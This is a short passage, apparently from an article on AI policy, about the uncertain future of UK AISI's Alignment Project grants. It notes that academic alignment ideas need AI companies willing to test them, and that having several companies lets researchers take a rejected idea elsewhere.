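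It is uncertain whether the support will last. UK AISI originally planned to take new applications in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely this year, though it promises other academic grants. Researchers with a new approach to alignment may need longer than one grant to develop it, and they also need a developer willing to try it on an advanced model. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* says that the fund is partly meant to take academic ideas into AI companies and test whether they work. When there are several companies, researchers can take an idea that one rejects to another, which they could not do if there were only a single project.
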